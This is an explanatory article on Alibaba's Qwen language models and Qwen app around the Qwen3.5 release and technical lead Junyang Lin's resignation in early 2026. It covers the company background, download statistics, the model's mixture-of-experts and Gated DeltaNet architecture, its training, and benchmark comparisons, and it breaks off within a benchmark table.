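# Qwen3.5 and the Qwen app in the weeks before Junyang Lin left Alibaba

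## Qwen, Alibaba and Junyang Lin up to February 2026

Qwen is a family of AI language models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Alibaba's consumer chatbot, the Qwen app, has also used the name since November 2025. Alibaba released a new generation of the models, Qwen3.5, between 16 February and 2 March 2026. The app gained users very quickly over the same weeks, which included the Lunar New Year holiday. Junyang Lin, the technical lead of the team that builds the models, resigned on 3 March.

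Alibaba was founded in 1999. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes the group as the world's largest retail commerce business by value of goods sold, citing figures from the research firm Analysys. Its main shopping platforms in China are Taobao and Tmall, and it also runs a travel service, Fliggy, and a rapid delivery business for meals and groceries. Its cloud division, Alibaba Cloud, rents out computing power. Alibaba ranks fourth in the world in this business and first in the Asia Pacific region, according to Gartner's revenue figures for 2025. The cloud division also includes the researchers who build the Qwen models, and the Qwen app lets people use Alibaba's shopping and delivery services by typing a request.

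### Open and closed models

A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Model names usually include the parameter count, so Qwen3-8B has about eight billion. Larger models tend to be more capable but need more expensive hardware. Training has two broad stages. Pre-training uses a very large body of text, and post-training then trains the model to follow instructions and work through problems.

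After training, a model's parameters, also called weights, are stored in files that can be copied. The maker of an open-weight model publishes those files, so other people can run the model on their own machines or train it further for a special purpose, which is called fine-tuning. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of how widely developers use open models, calls "open-weight" the most precise term because the training data and code may stay private. Alibaba and most news reports use "open-source" for the same thing. A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and customers use it through an app or an API, a connection that lets their software send requests, usually for a fee per token.

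The licence determines what people may do with a model's published weights. Most of the recent open Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use the work for any purpose, change it and sell it, as long as they keep the legal notices. Alibaba used more restrictive licences for some models in the Qwen2.5 generation of 2024. The largest came under the company's own licence, and the 3B model under one that ruled out commercial use.

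### The models from 2023 to 2025

Alibaba was training large models well before the public had heard of Qwen. Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of its research arm, Tongyi Lab, told the Chinese outlet LatePost that his researchers began work in 2019 on models that handle both text and images, and in 2021 released one, M6, with a trillion parameters. Pandaily published the interview in English as *The Mind Behind Qwen3*.

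Alibaba released a test version of Qwen in April 2023 under the name Tongyi Qianwen. It published the first weights, for a 7B model, that August, and opened the chatbot to the public in September after regulators cleared it. Qwen2 followed in June 2024 and Qwen2.5 that September. Lambert and Brand treat Qwen2.5 as the pivotal release. Until then, developers building on someone else's weights had usually started from Meta's Llama models, and afterwards a growing share started from Qwen. By September 2025, Qwen had passed Llama in total downloads.

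Qwen3 came out at the end of April 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba had previously kept ordinary chat models separate from "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Qwen3 combined the two, and developers could switch the reasoning on or off and cap the tokens it used. Alibaba published eight sizes under Apache 2.0. Six of them, from 0.6B to 32B, were dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The other two were mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token; the larger had 235 billion and used 22 billion at a time. Zhou recommended the 4B model for phones and the 8B for personal computers or cars, and said companies liked the 32B best.

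Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, the strongest model of that generation, in September 2025. It has more than a trillion parameters, and customers could use it only through Alibaba's own services. By then, Alibaba was giving away a wide range of small and medium models and some large ones, while charging for access to the strongest.

### Why Alibaba gives weights away

Alibaba earns nothing directly when someone downloads an open-weight model. Its executives expect to make money in other ways, mostly through cloud computing. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) summarises remarks that Tsai, the group's chairman, made at a summit in Dubai shortly before Qwen3.5 came out. He argued that companies that only make models struggle to earn money from open ones. Alibaba also charges other firms to train and run their models on its computers.

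The year before, Zhou had made a broader case for open models, arguing that a free model lets a company experiment without first justifying the expense, and that outside developers improve the technology and report back on it. He also thought staying closed was riskier, because open technology tends to at least catch up, as the Android phone system and the data-processing tool Spark had done. His interviewer raised a less flattering theory, attributing it to a former Microsoft colleague of Zhou's, that the company in first place keeps its models closed and the one in second place opens them.

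Alibaba's financial results give some support to Tsai's argument. Alibaba Cloud's revenue grew 34% in the September quarter of 2025, and its revenue from AI products more than doubled. Those totals do not separate customers who came because of Qwen's open models from those who would have rented the machines anyway. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026), which translates reporting by the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr, describes questions inside Alibaba about whether open models were losing it sales, since a firm that can run Qwen for free on its own hardware has less reason to pay for Alibaba's API.

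### Junyang Lin

Lin, born in 1993 and often called Justin Lin in English, took a master's degree in linguistics and applied linguistics at Peking University. In 2019 he joined DAMO Academy, then Alibaba's main research institute. His early work there dealt with language processing for search and product recommendations, according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026).

The date Lin took charge of Qwen is less clear. Caixin's profile puts it in late 2022, when Alibaba moved DAMO's language and vision teams into Alibaba Cloud to form Tongyi Lab. Caixin's earlier article *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) also has him heading the Qwen project from 2022, but it identifies Zhou Chang as the former technical head of Alibaba's large models and dates Zhou's move to its rival ByteDance to 2024. Lin may therefore have run the project from 2022 and become the senior technical figure only in 2024.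 Both dates are uncertain because they come from machine-written digests that Caixin attaches to its articles, and the profile's digest gives the wrong year for Lin's departure.

In 2025, Alibaba promoted Lin to P10, one of its highest technical ranks. At 32, he was the youngest person in the company to hold it. Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025) reported in October that he had also started a small robotics group within Qwen, which already made models for text, images and sound.

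Lin was the public face of Qwen among developers abroad, but he seems to have had less to do with the decision to publish the weights than outsiders often assumed. Insiders told Caixin that Zhou Jingren had set the open-source strategy, and Pandaily calls Zhou the main decision-maker on it.

### The model team and the app unit

Lin's team built the models but did not run the Qwen app. The team belonged to Tongyi Lab, inside Alibaba Cloud, and Lin reported directly to Zhou Jingren, according to an insider in Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*. The app belonged to a consumer business under Wu Jia, an Alibaba vice president who had earlier run user operations at Taobao.

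The split went back to late 2024. Chen (2024), in *Alibaba Reshaped Chatbot Team to Expand AI in Consumer Apps, Sources Say*, reported that Alibaba was dividing the Tongyi Qianwen staff. The researchers would stay in the cloud division, while the people who worked on the consumer application would move to Wu's group, which already ran Quark, a productivity app with AI features. The chatbot, then called Tongyi, was doing poorly. In June 2024 it ranked fourth among Chinese apps of its kind and had an uninstall rate of 62%, nearly double that of Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to figures Chen cites from the research firm QuestMobile. When LatePost asked Zhou why he had given up the consumer products, he said the teams were specialising, with Tongyi Lab concentrating on research and Wu's staff on user experience and operations. He added that he and Wu talked often.

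In November 2025 Alibaba upgraded the Tongyi app and renamed it Qwen (Fan, 2025, *Alibaba launches new app to take OpenAI*). The following month it formed a larger consumer group under Wu. *Alibaba builds Qwen consumer arm* (KrASIA, 2025) lists the Qwen chatbot, Quark, the UC Browser and AI hardware such as smart glasses as parts of the group.

Lin's work therefore reached the app's users through the models it depended on, but Wu was responsible for product design, marketing and growth. News reports often confuse the models with the app. In *Qwen AI Head Quits*, for example, Zhang (2026) calls Lin an executive of Alibaba's "artificial intelligence assistant", describes that assistant as releasing open models, and names him as a key leader of the app's launch. The two are easy to confuse because Alibaba had put its models and consumer apps under the single name Qwen only days before Lin resigned,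 and because Tongyi Lab also ran its own chat website, Qwen Chat, which Zhou described as a simple way for developers around the world to try the newest models. Alibaba brought the lab and the consumer business into one group, Alibaba Token Hub, on 16 March 2026, after Lin had left.

### How widely developers used the open models

People usually measure an open model's reach by its downloads from Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models. Alibaba Cloud (2026) reported that the Qwen family had passed one billion total downloads there by 21 January 2026.

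That figure is hard to reconcile with another from the same month. Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026), published on 13 January, got the 700 million figure from the Qwen team. Qwen cannot have added 300 million downloads in about a week, since Lambert and Brand count 87.5 million for the whole of December. The two totals presumably cover different sets of models. Lambert and Brand's total, which runs to the end of February, is 942.1 million. One would expect a lower figure from them, because they leave out several kinds of model, such as image generators and the embedding models that search engines use, and they filtered suspicious spikes out of the older data. Llama, in second place, had 476 million.

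Similar confusion arose in August 2026, when Alibaba announced more than three billion downloads and Hugging Face published a count of 2.045 billion. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* took the difference to mean that Alibaba had inflated its lead. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, described the three billion as the total for the past six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, gives the likeliest explanation, which is that Alibaba's figure covers all platforms since the beginning, while the 2.045 billion covers only Hugging Face in 2026. One billion downloads by late January and two billion since then add up to about three billion, although that leaves little room for downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own model-sharing site. Qwen was far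 ahead on any of these readings, since Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google's models in 2026 and 227 million for Meta's.

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts a download for every request for one designated file in a model's folder, by default a small settings file called config.json. Requests that check the file's details without fetching it also count, and the standard figures include repeat requests by the same user. An automated test that reloads a model every night therefore adds about thirty downloads a month. A company that copies a model once adds only one download, even if it serves a million customers from that copy.

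Small models gain most from this kind of automated traffic, and Qwen is strongest in small models. By Lambert and Brand's count, six Qwen3 models of 8B parameters or fewer drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models of six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. The ranking is different on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to models on other companies' servers and records how many tokens each model handles. DeepSeek and Xiaomi led among open models there in January 2026, with 31% and 27% of the tokens. OpenRouter's data cover only the ten most used models each month, so they can undercount a family like Qwen, whose use is spread over many models. Still, they suggest that Qwen's lead in downloads overstates its share of actual use.

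Derivatives, the models that developers make by fine-tuning existing ones, are better evidence of Qwen's influence because a developer has to train and publish each one. In February 2026, 69% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand tracked started from a Qwen model. DeepSeek, a competitor, had based some of the smaller versions of R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, on Qwen models.

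None of these figures applies to the Qwen app, whose users chat with a model on Alibaba's servers instead of downloading one. The 10 million downloads that Alibaba (2025) announced for the app's first week were app installations.

### Dates from 17 November 2025 to 4 March 2026

- 17 November 2025: Alibaba opens the Qwen app to the public as a beta.
- 9 December 2025: Alibaba merges two units into a consumer group for Qwen under Wu Jia, by the date in Caixin's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026).
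- 14 January 2026: Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the app has passed 100 million monthly active users, meaning people who open it at least once in a month.
- January 2026: Alibaba connects the app to its shopping, delivery and travel services. Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's coding models, leaves for Meta.
- 21 January 2026: Qwen models stand at more than one billion Hugging Face downloads, by Alibaba's count.
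- 16 February 2026, Lunar New Year's Eve: Alibaba releases the first Qwen3.5 model.
- 2 March 2026: The Qwen team publishes four small Qwen3.5 models, and Elon Musk praises them on X.
- 3 March 2026: Lin submits his resignation in the afternoon.
- 4 March 2026: Lin announces his departure on X shortly after midnight, Beijing time. At about one in the afternoon Tongyi Lab holds an emergency staff meeting.

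## How Qwen3.5-397B-A17B works

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which Alibaba released on 16 February 2026, takes in text, images and video and produces text. It has 397 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Most of the design comes from Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model that the Qwen team published in September 2025. Alibaba Cloud's post announcing that model, *Qwen3-Next*, ended with a plan to refine the design into Qwen3.5.

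The model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the list through 60 layers. Each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The layer then processes the token by itself. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

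Qwen3.5 uses a mixture of experts to reduce the computation needed to process each token by itself, and a method called Gated DeltaNet to reduce the computation needed to bring in information from earlier tokens.

### The mixture of experts

Each layer of Qwen3.5 has 512 small networks, called experts, where a dense model would have a single large one. A router scores all 512 for each token and sends the token only to the 10 highest-scoring experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The layer then combines the outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores. The router and the experts are trained together, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts.

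Based on the dimensions in Qwen's model card, the experts hold nearly all of the model's parameters. Each expert consists of three grids of numbers. Two of them each convert the token's 4,096 numbers into 1,024, and the third converts the result back, so an expert has 3 × 4,096 × 1,024, or about 12.6 million, parameters. Each of the 60 layers has 513 experts, counting the shared one, for a total of about 387 billion parameters. A token passes through 11 experts per layer and therefore uses about 8.3 billion of them.

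The same dimensions give a rough estimate for the other parts:

| Part of the model | Parameters (billions) | Used for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 387 | 8.3 |
| Attention and Gated DeltaNet | 7 | 7 |
| Tables that turn tokens into numbers and back | 2 | 2 |
| Image encoder, routers and the rest | under 1 | under 1 |
| Total | 397 | about 17 |

The experts make up about 97% of the model but supply only half of the parameters that any one token uses. This design saves computation but not memory, because the next token may use different experts and all 397 billion parameters have to stay loaded. They take up about 794 GB in the 2-byte format Alibaba published, and Qwen's sample commands split the model across eight GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose page on the model draws on its configuration files, also lists a compressed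 version that uses 1-byte numbers and would need about half as much memory.

Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models used 8 of 128 experts for each token, or about 6%. Qwen3.5 uses 10 of 512, or about 2%. The reason for the change dates back to Qwen3-Next, when Alibaba Cloud reported that training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, fell steadily as the team added experts while keeping the number in use fixed. The loss fell this way when the team also balanced the load across experts during training. A router that keeps sending tokens to the same few experts leaves the others with little to learn from.

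### Attention and its growing memory

Standard attention, also called full attention, gives each token direct access to every earlier token. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a short list of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. If a contract names a price on page 3 and a question about it comes on page 300, attention can draw directly on the tokens that contain the price.

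To do this, the model has to keep the key and value of every token so far and search through all of them for each new token. The memory it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. The total work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the length, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work.

In Qwen3.5, a full-attention layer stores two keys and two values for each token, each 256 numbers long. That is 1,024 numbers, or 2,048 bytes at 2 bytes per number. At 262,144 tokens, the context window for which Qwen trained the model, one layer stores about 0.54 GB. Only every fourth layer uses full attention, so a single conversation of that length needs about 8 GB for those 15 layers, on top of the model itself. If all 60 layers used full attention, it would need 32 GB.

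### Gated DeltaNet

The other 45 layers use Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh developed at MIT and Nvidia and described in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024). It is a form of linear attention, a family of methods whose total work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size grid of numbers, called the state, and updates it with each token instead of keeping a record of individual tokens. Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5 has 64 states, one for each of its parallel "heads", and each state measures 128 by 128.

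The update rule is:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ (αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ)) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

The layer then reads its output, oₜ, from the new state:

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The symbols mean the following:

- Sₜ is the state after token number t, and Sₜ₋₁ is the state just before it.
- kₜ is the token's key, a list of 128 numbers that works as an address in the state. The layer scales it to length 1.
- vₜ is the token's value, the 128 numbers to store at that address.
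- qₜ is the token's query, the address from which the layer reads.
- αₜ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old state that survives.
- βₜ, between 0 and 1, is the strength with which the layer writes the new value.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that vₜkₜᵀ is a 128-by-128 grid.

The rule reduces old information in two ways. It first multiplies the whole state by the factor αₜ. It then removes a fraction βₜ of what remains at the address kₜ and adds the same fraction of the new value. Reading from that address then gives αₜ(1 − βₜ) times the old value plus βₜ times the new one.

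Suppose αₜ is 0.99 and βₜ is 0.8. The old value at that address drops to about a fifth of its former strength, and the layer adds the new value at four fifths strength. Values at unrelated addresses keep 99% of their strength, so an αₜ near 1 lets the layer update one entry while barely changing the others. An αₜ near 0 erases almost all of the state, which is useful when the text changes subject. The layer computes αₜ and βₜ for each token, so how much survives depends on the text.

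Yang and colleagues created the rule by combining two earlier designs, Mamba2 and DeltaNet. Mamba2 could only fade everything at once, so it could not drop one outdated fact without weakening the rest. DeltaNet could replace single entries but had no quick way to clear the state.

The saving depends on how long the text is. The table shows the memory for one conversation, with 2-byte numbers throughout:

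| Tokens so far | 15 full-attention layers | 45 Gated DeltaNet layers | If all 60 layers used full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.03 GB | 0.09 GB | 0.13 GB |
| 32,768 | 1.0 GB | 0.09 GB | 4.0 GB |
| 262,144 | 8.1 GB | 0.09 GB | 32 GB |
| 1,010,000 | 31 GB | 0.09 GB | 124 GB |

The two designs need the same memory at 1,024 tokens, and the hybrid needs less beyond that. The state may be larger in practice. Modular, which makes software for running models, uses 4-byte numbers for it by default, which would bring the 45 layers to about 0.19 GB, still far less than the 8 GB for full attention.

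### What linear attention gives up

A fixed-size state cannot hold an unlimited amount of text. With keys of 128 numbers, it has room for at most 128 addresses that do not overlap at all. Beyond that, entries start to blur into one another, which Yang and colleagues call "memory collisions", and the layer can no longer return exactly what it stored.

The researchers trained several small models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. On six tests of finding facts in real documents, the pure Gated DeltaNet model averaged 30.6% and a model with standard attention averaged 37.0%. The gap was widest on a test called FDA, where they scored 23.7% and 52.2%. Two hybrids that added attention over the most recent 2,000 tokens scored 39.0% and 40.1%, higher than either pure design. The researchers had cut the test documents to 2,000 tokens, so the hybrids' attention covered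 the whole text, much as the full-attention layers in Qwen3.5 do.

In another of their tests, models had to find a number hidden in a long essay. Gated DeltaNet found it 92.2% of the time at 4,000 tokens but only 29.6% at 8,000. The models had trained on texts of 4,000 tokens, so some of the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar length.

The Qwen team reached the same conclusion with Qwen3-Next. Alibaba Cloud described linear attention as "fast but weak at recall" and standard attention as expensive and slow, and reported that using three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer beat using either kind alone. The Qwen team published evidence for such a comparison only later. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), its August paper on a successor model, compares three versions of a 25B model based on Qwen3.5's design, each trained on 480 billion tokens. The hybrid with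 Gated DeltaNet averaged 53.8% over nine tests, compared with 49.9% for full attention in every layer and 51.2% for a hybrid that replaced Gated DeltaNet with attention to only the last 128 tokens.

Surprisingly, the more efficient design also scored higher, though according to the paper, the comparison does not isolate which component is responsible. The nine tests cover general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, and provide little evidence about the design's known weakness, finding a detail in a very long document. On that kind of task, Alibaba Cloud reported that Qwen3-Next beat the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval tasks, at lengths up to 256,000 tokens. The two models also differed in their training, so the layers may not account for all of the improvement.

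Later measurements suggest that most of the linear-attention heads deal with fairly recent text. In *FlashQLA*, a paper from Alibaba and Zhejiang University, Xi Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that fading alone would reduce old information to less than 0.005% of its original strength in fewer than 8,000 tokens in 66.9% of the heads of one Qwen3.8 model and 80.7% of the heads of another. They did not measure Qwen3.5, which uses the same mechanism but may have heads that behave differently. If its heads are similar, Qwen3.5 relies mainly on its 15 full-attention layers, with help from a minority of slow-fading heads, to recall something from 200,000 tokens earlier.

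Because there are so few of these layers, it is more important that each works well. One known problem is the attention sink. The weights in standard attention must add up to one, so even when nothing in the text is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, usually to the first token. Qwen3.5 adds a gate after each attention layer that can reduce the output towards zero, so the layer no longer needs to place unused weight on an irrelevant token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training methods, cites the 2025 research behind this gate, in which the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

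The two kinds of layer also keep track of word order differently. The full-attention layers mark each token's position by rotating a quarter of the numbers in its query and key, a method called rotary position encoding. Gated DeltaNet layers don't mark positions. They get local word order from blending each token with the three before it, and the rest of the word order from the sequence in which tokens enter the state. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that when the Qwen team removed the position marking from the full-attention layers as well, the model did about equally well in pre-training, but after post-training it was much more likely to keep writing without stopping.

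### Decoding speed

Alibaba's claims about speed concern decoding, the stage at which a model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU has to fetch the parameters it needs and the stored record of the conversation from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A smaller record takes less time to fetch and leaves room for more conversations at once. A server with 320 GB free after loading the model could hold about 10 conversations of 262,144 tokens if all 60 layers used full attention, and nearly 40 with the hybrid design.

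*Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement, reports the gain as throughput, the number of tokens a system generates per second across all requests. With 32,000 tokens of context, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had 8.6 times the throughput of Qwen3-Max and 3.5 times that of Qwen3-235B-A22B. With 256,000 tokens, it had 19.0 and 7.2 times their throughput, respectively.

The second comparison is more informative, because Qwen3-Max is so large that almost any model of Qwen3.5's size would be faster. Qwen3-235B-A22B is smaller than Qwen3.5 overall but uses 22 billion parameters per token to Qwen3.5's 17 billion. That difference alone should make Qwen3.5 about 1.3 times as fast. The rest of the gain must come from its smaller conversation record, other savings, or the way Alibaba set up the test. The smaller record plausibly explains much of it, since the advantage roughly doubled as the context grew from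 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. But the announcement gives only the ratios, without the hardware or the number of simultaneous requests, so outsiders cannot reproduce them exactly.

Multi-token prediction also speeds up decoding. An extra module predicts the next few tokens, the main model checks them in a single pass, and the software keeps those before the first mistake. vLLM (2025), the project behind a widely used program for running models, noted that this lets Qwen3-Next produce several tokens per step. The benefit depends on how often the predictions are right, so it is larger for predictable text, such as routine code, than for unusual text.

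These ratios exclude the time the model takes to read a long prompt before it starts to answer. Gated DeltaNet is harder to run efficiently at that stage. The software divides the prompt into chunks, and each chunk's starting state depends on the previous chunk, so a GPU cannot simply process them all at once. In November 2026, Xi Lin and colleagues presented software that ran this computation 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast on one GPU as a common open-source version. Users who ran Qwen3.5 at its launch therefore probably got less speed than the design allows. Qwen also warned in the model card that throughput would vary considerably between serving programs.

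### Training on text, images and video

Qwen3.5 handles text and images in one model, whereas the previous generation had separate models, Qwen3 for text and Qwen3-VL for images. An image encoder turns a picture or video frame into the same kind of lists of numbers that the model uses for text tokens, and the model's layers process them all in one sequence. Alibaba trained the model on these mixed sequences from an early stage, an approach called early fusion. It is more common to finish training a text model before attaching the image encoder.

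Training on images and text together is hard to do efficiently at scale, because they need different amounts of computation in different parts of the model, which leaves some machines idle. Alibaba Cloud said it had organised the image and language parts separately and overlapped their computation, and that training on mixed data was nearly as fast as training on text alone. The team also used 1-byte numbers for much of the arithmetic and kept 2-byte numbers for the layers sensitive to lower precision. It said this halved the memory needed for intermediate results and made training more than 10% faster.

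The vocabulary grew from about 150,000 tokens to about 250,000. A larger vocabulary has room for more whole words, particularly in languages whose words a smaller one would break into fragments, so the same text takes fewer tokens. Alibaba put the improvement at 10 to 60% for most languages. Users, who pay by the token, therefore pay less for the same text and can fit more of it in the context window. The extra 100,000 entries add about 0.8 billion parameters, or 0.2% of the model.

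Alibaba also raised the number of supported languages and dialects from 119 to 201. A community article on Hugging Face, *Qwen3.5* (2026), calls this the broadest coverage of any open model its writer knew of. It adds that Qwen tends to define language support generously, and that quality may be poor in languages with little training text.

### Reinforcement learning over many environments

The Qwen team used reinforcement learning in the last part of training. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. An environment supplies the task, the tools and the scoring. For an agent, a model that takes a series of actions on a user's behalf, the environment might be a code repository with a bug and tests that pass once the bug is fixed.

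Alibaba Cloud attributed most of the post-training improvement over Qwen3 to a large increase in the number of such tasks. It said the team chose environments for difficulty and variety and did not target particular benchmarks. As evidence, it showed that the model's average rank on five tests of tool use and planning improved as training covered more environments. An average rank is weak evidence because it depends on which other models are included and hides the size of the score differences.

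During training on agent tasks, one attempt may take a few seconds and another an hour, and machines that have to wait for the slowest attempt stand idle. The team therefore used separate machines to generate attempts and to update the model, and let the two groups run without waiting for each other. As a result, some attempts come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, so the system limits how old an attempt may be.

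Because the model is a mixture of experts, tiny rounding differences can lead the router to choose different experts in the copy that generates an attempt and the copy that learns from it. The team therefore recorded the router's choices during generation and reused them in training, a technique it calls "rollout router replay". It reported that these measures together made the process three to five times as fast, but did not describe the baseline system.

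Qwen's model card refers to reinforcement learning "across million-agent environments". The announcement describes a training system that can support agent setups and environments on the scale of a million. Neither source gives the number of distinct tasks used in training, so the million could include many copies of a few thousand tasks.

### The open model and Qwen3.5-Plus

On the first day, Alibaba released Qwen3.5-397B-A17B for anyone to download under the Apache 2.0 licence and offered a hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus, through Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio. Qwen's model card describes Plus as corresponding to the open model, with extra features for commercial use. Plus runs only on Alibaba's servers, so outsiders cannot check whether its parameters are the same as the open model's.

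The clearest difference is the context window, which is one million tokens by default in Plus and 262,144 in the open model. Users can extend the open model to 1,010,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales the position encoding to cover longer texts. Qwen advises doing so only when needed, because the common serving programs apply the same rescaling to every text, which may worsen results on short ones. A conversation of 1,010,000 tokens also needs about 31 GB of memory, by the calculation above.

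Plus also comes with tools, including web search and a program for running code, and the model can choose when to use them. People who run the open model have to connect their own tools. Both versions reason in writing before they answer unless the user turns this off. Qwen3 let users do that by typing a short command into the conversation, but Qwen3.5 officially supports only a software setting.

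### What Alibaba left undisclosed

The published files are not enough to reproduce the model. Alibaba did not release the training data or list its sources. It said the model was trained on many more tokens of combined image and text data than Qwen3, and that its training system had scaled to "tens of trillions" of tokens. It did not give an exact total, though it had for Qwen3. It also did not publish the amount of computing power used, the cost, the reinforcement learning environments or the rules for scoring them.

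In the launch announcement, Alibaba promised more results in an "upcoming technical report", but that report does not seem to have appeared. SemiAnalysis notes that Alibaba has not published one and bases its description of the model on the announcement, the model card and the configuration file. Researchers were still citing the announcement in November 2026. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites technical reports for Qwen3, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, but only the blog post for Qwen3.5. Alibaba published the Qwen3 report in May 2025, within weeks of releasing the model.

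Two later papers fill some of the gaps. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from April, covers a related model that also listens and speaks. That model started from Qwen3.5's parameters and reuses its image encoder and vocabulary, so the report's description of those parts also applies to the flagship. Its training data figures, such as a stage of about 4 trillion tokens, cover only Omni's additional training. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, from August, shows that Qwen3.5 was trained with AdamW, a standard method for adjusting parameters. Neither paper identifies the data and environments that produced the flagship's abilities, so outsiders cannot check most of Alibaba's explanation of why the model improved, though they can check the architecture in the published files.

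### Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5

Three other Chinese developers released large open-weight models in the three weeks before Qwen3.5. According to the Hugging Face community article, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January, and Zhipu's GLM-5 and MiniMax's M2.5 both came out on 11 February. All three are also mixtures of experts. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token, roughly 3%. MiniMax M2.5 is a smaller model and uses 10 billion, about the same share as Qwen3.5's 4%.

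The models differ much more in how they handle attention. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 use multi-head latent attention, a method from DeepSeek that compresses the keys and values before storing them. This reduces the storage needed for each token, but the total still grows with the text, and the model still has to search all of it for each new token. GLM-5 adds a second DeepSeek method, sparse attention, in which a small component that needs little compute first scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the highest-scoring ones. MiniMax M2.5 kept full attention in every layer, which the article attributes to a concern for reliability.

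Gated DeltaNet saves the most memory per layer but permanently discards detail. Sparse attention keeps everything but can miss a passage if its low-compute component scores that passage too low. Full attention avoids both problems but needs the most compute on long texts. No one has published a comparison of all these methods in models with the same size and training data, so the models' overall test scores cannot show which is best.

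According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the Qwen team kept its hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and gated attention from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, and the smaller Qwen3.5 models also use it. The team changed the design in August 2026 with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of Qwen4. That model still uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, but it replaces full attention in the fourth with a sparse method that builds on DeepSeek's.

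## How Qwen3.5-397B-A17B compared with the leading closed models

Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as "rivaling leading frontier models in both versatility and performance". Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.5-Plus, Undercutting Gemini 3 Pro on Cost* (2026) reported that Alibaba also said the model matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro at a fraction of the cost. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba releases multimodal Qwen3.5 mixture of experts model* (2026) reported the narrower claim that the model could beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at some tasks.

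Alibaba's own figures support the narrow claim. Whether the broader claims hold depends on the choice of tests and on whether the comparison includes closed models released in early February.

### Alibaba's results on text

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Qwen's model card has one table of benchmark scores for language and another for images and video. Both compare Qwen3.5 with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out between 18 November and 11 December 2025. The language table has 40 rows, including these ten:

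| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Follow exact instructions about an answer | 75.4 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| MultiChallenge | Stay consistent with earlier turns of a conversation | 57.9 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer very hard expert questions, with web search | 45.5 | 43.4 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
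| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 65.8 | 67.8 | 59.2 | 69.0 |
| NOVA-63 | Answer exam questions in several languages | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 59.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer the same kind of question from memory | 35.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 28.7 |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 92.4 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 88.4 |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long documents | 72.7 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 68.7 |
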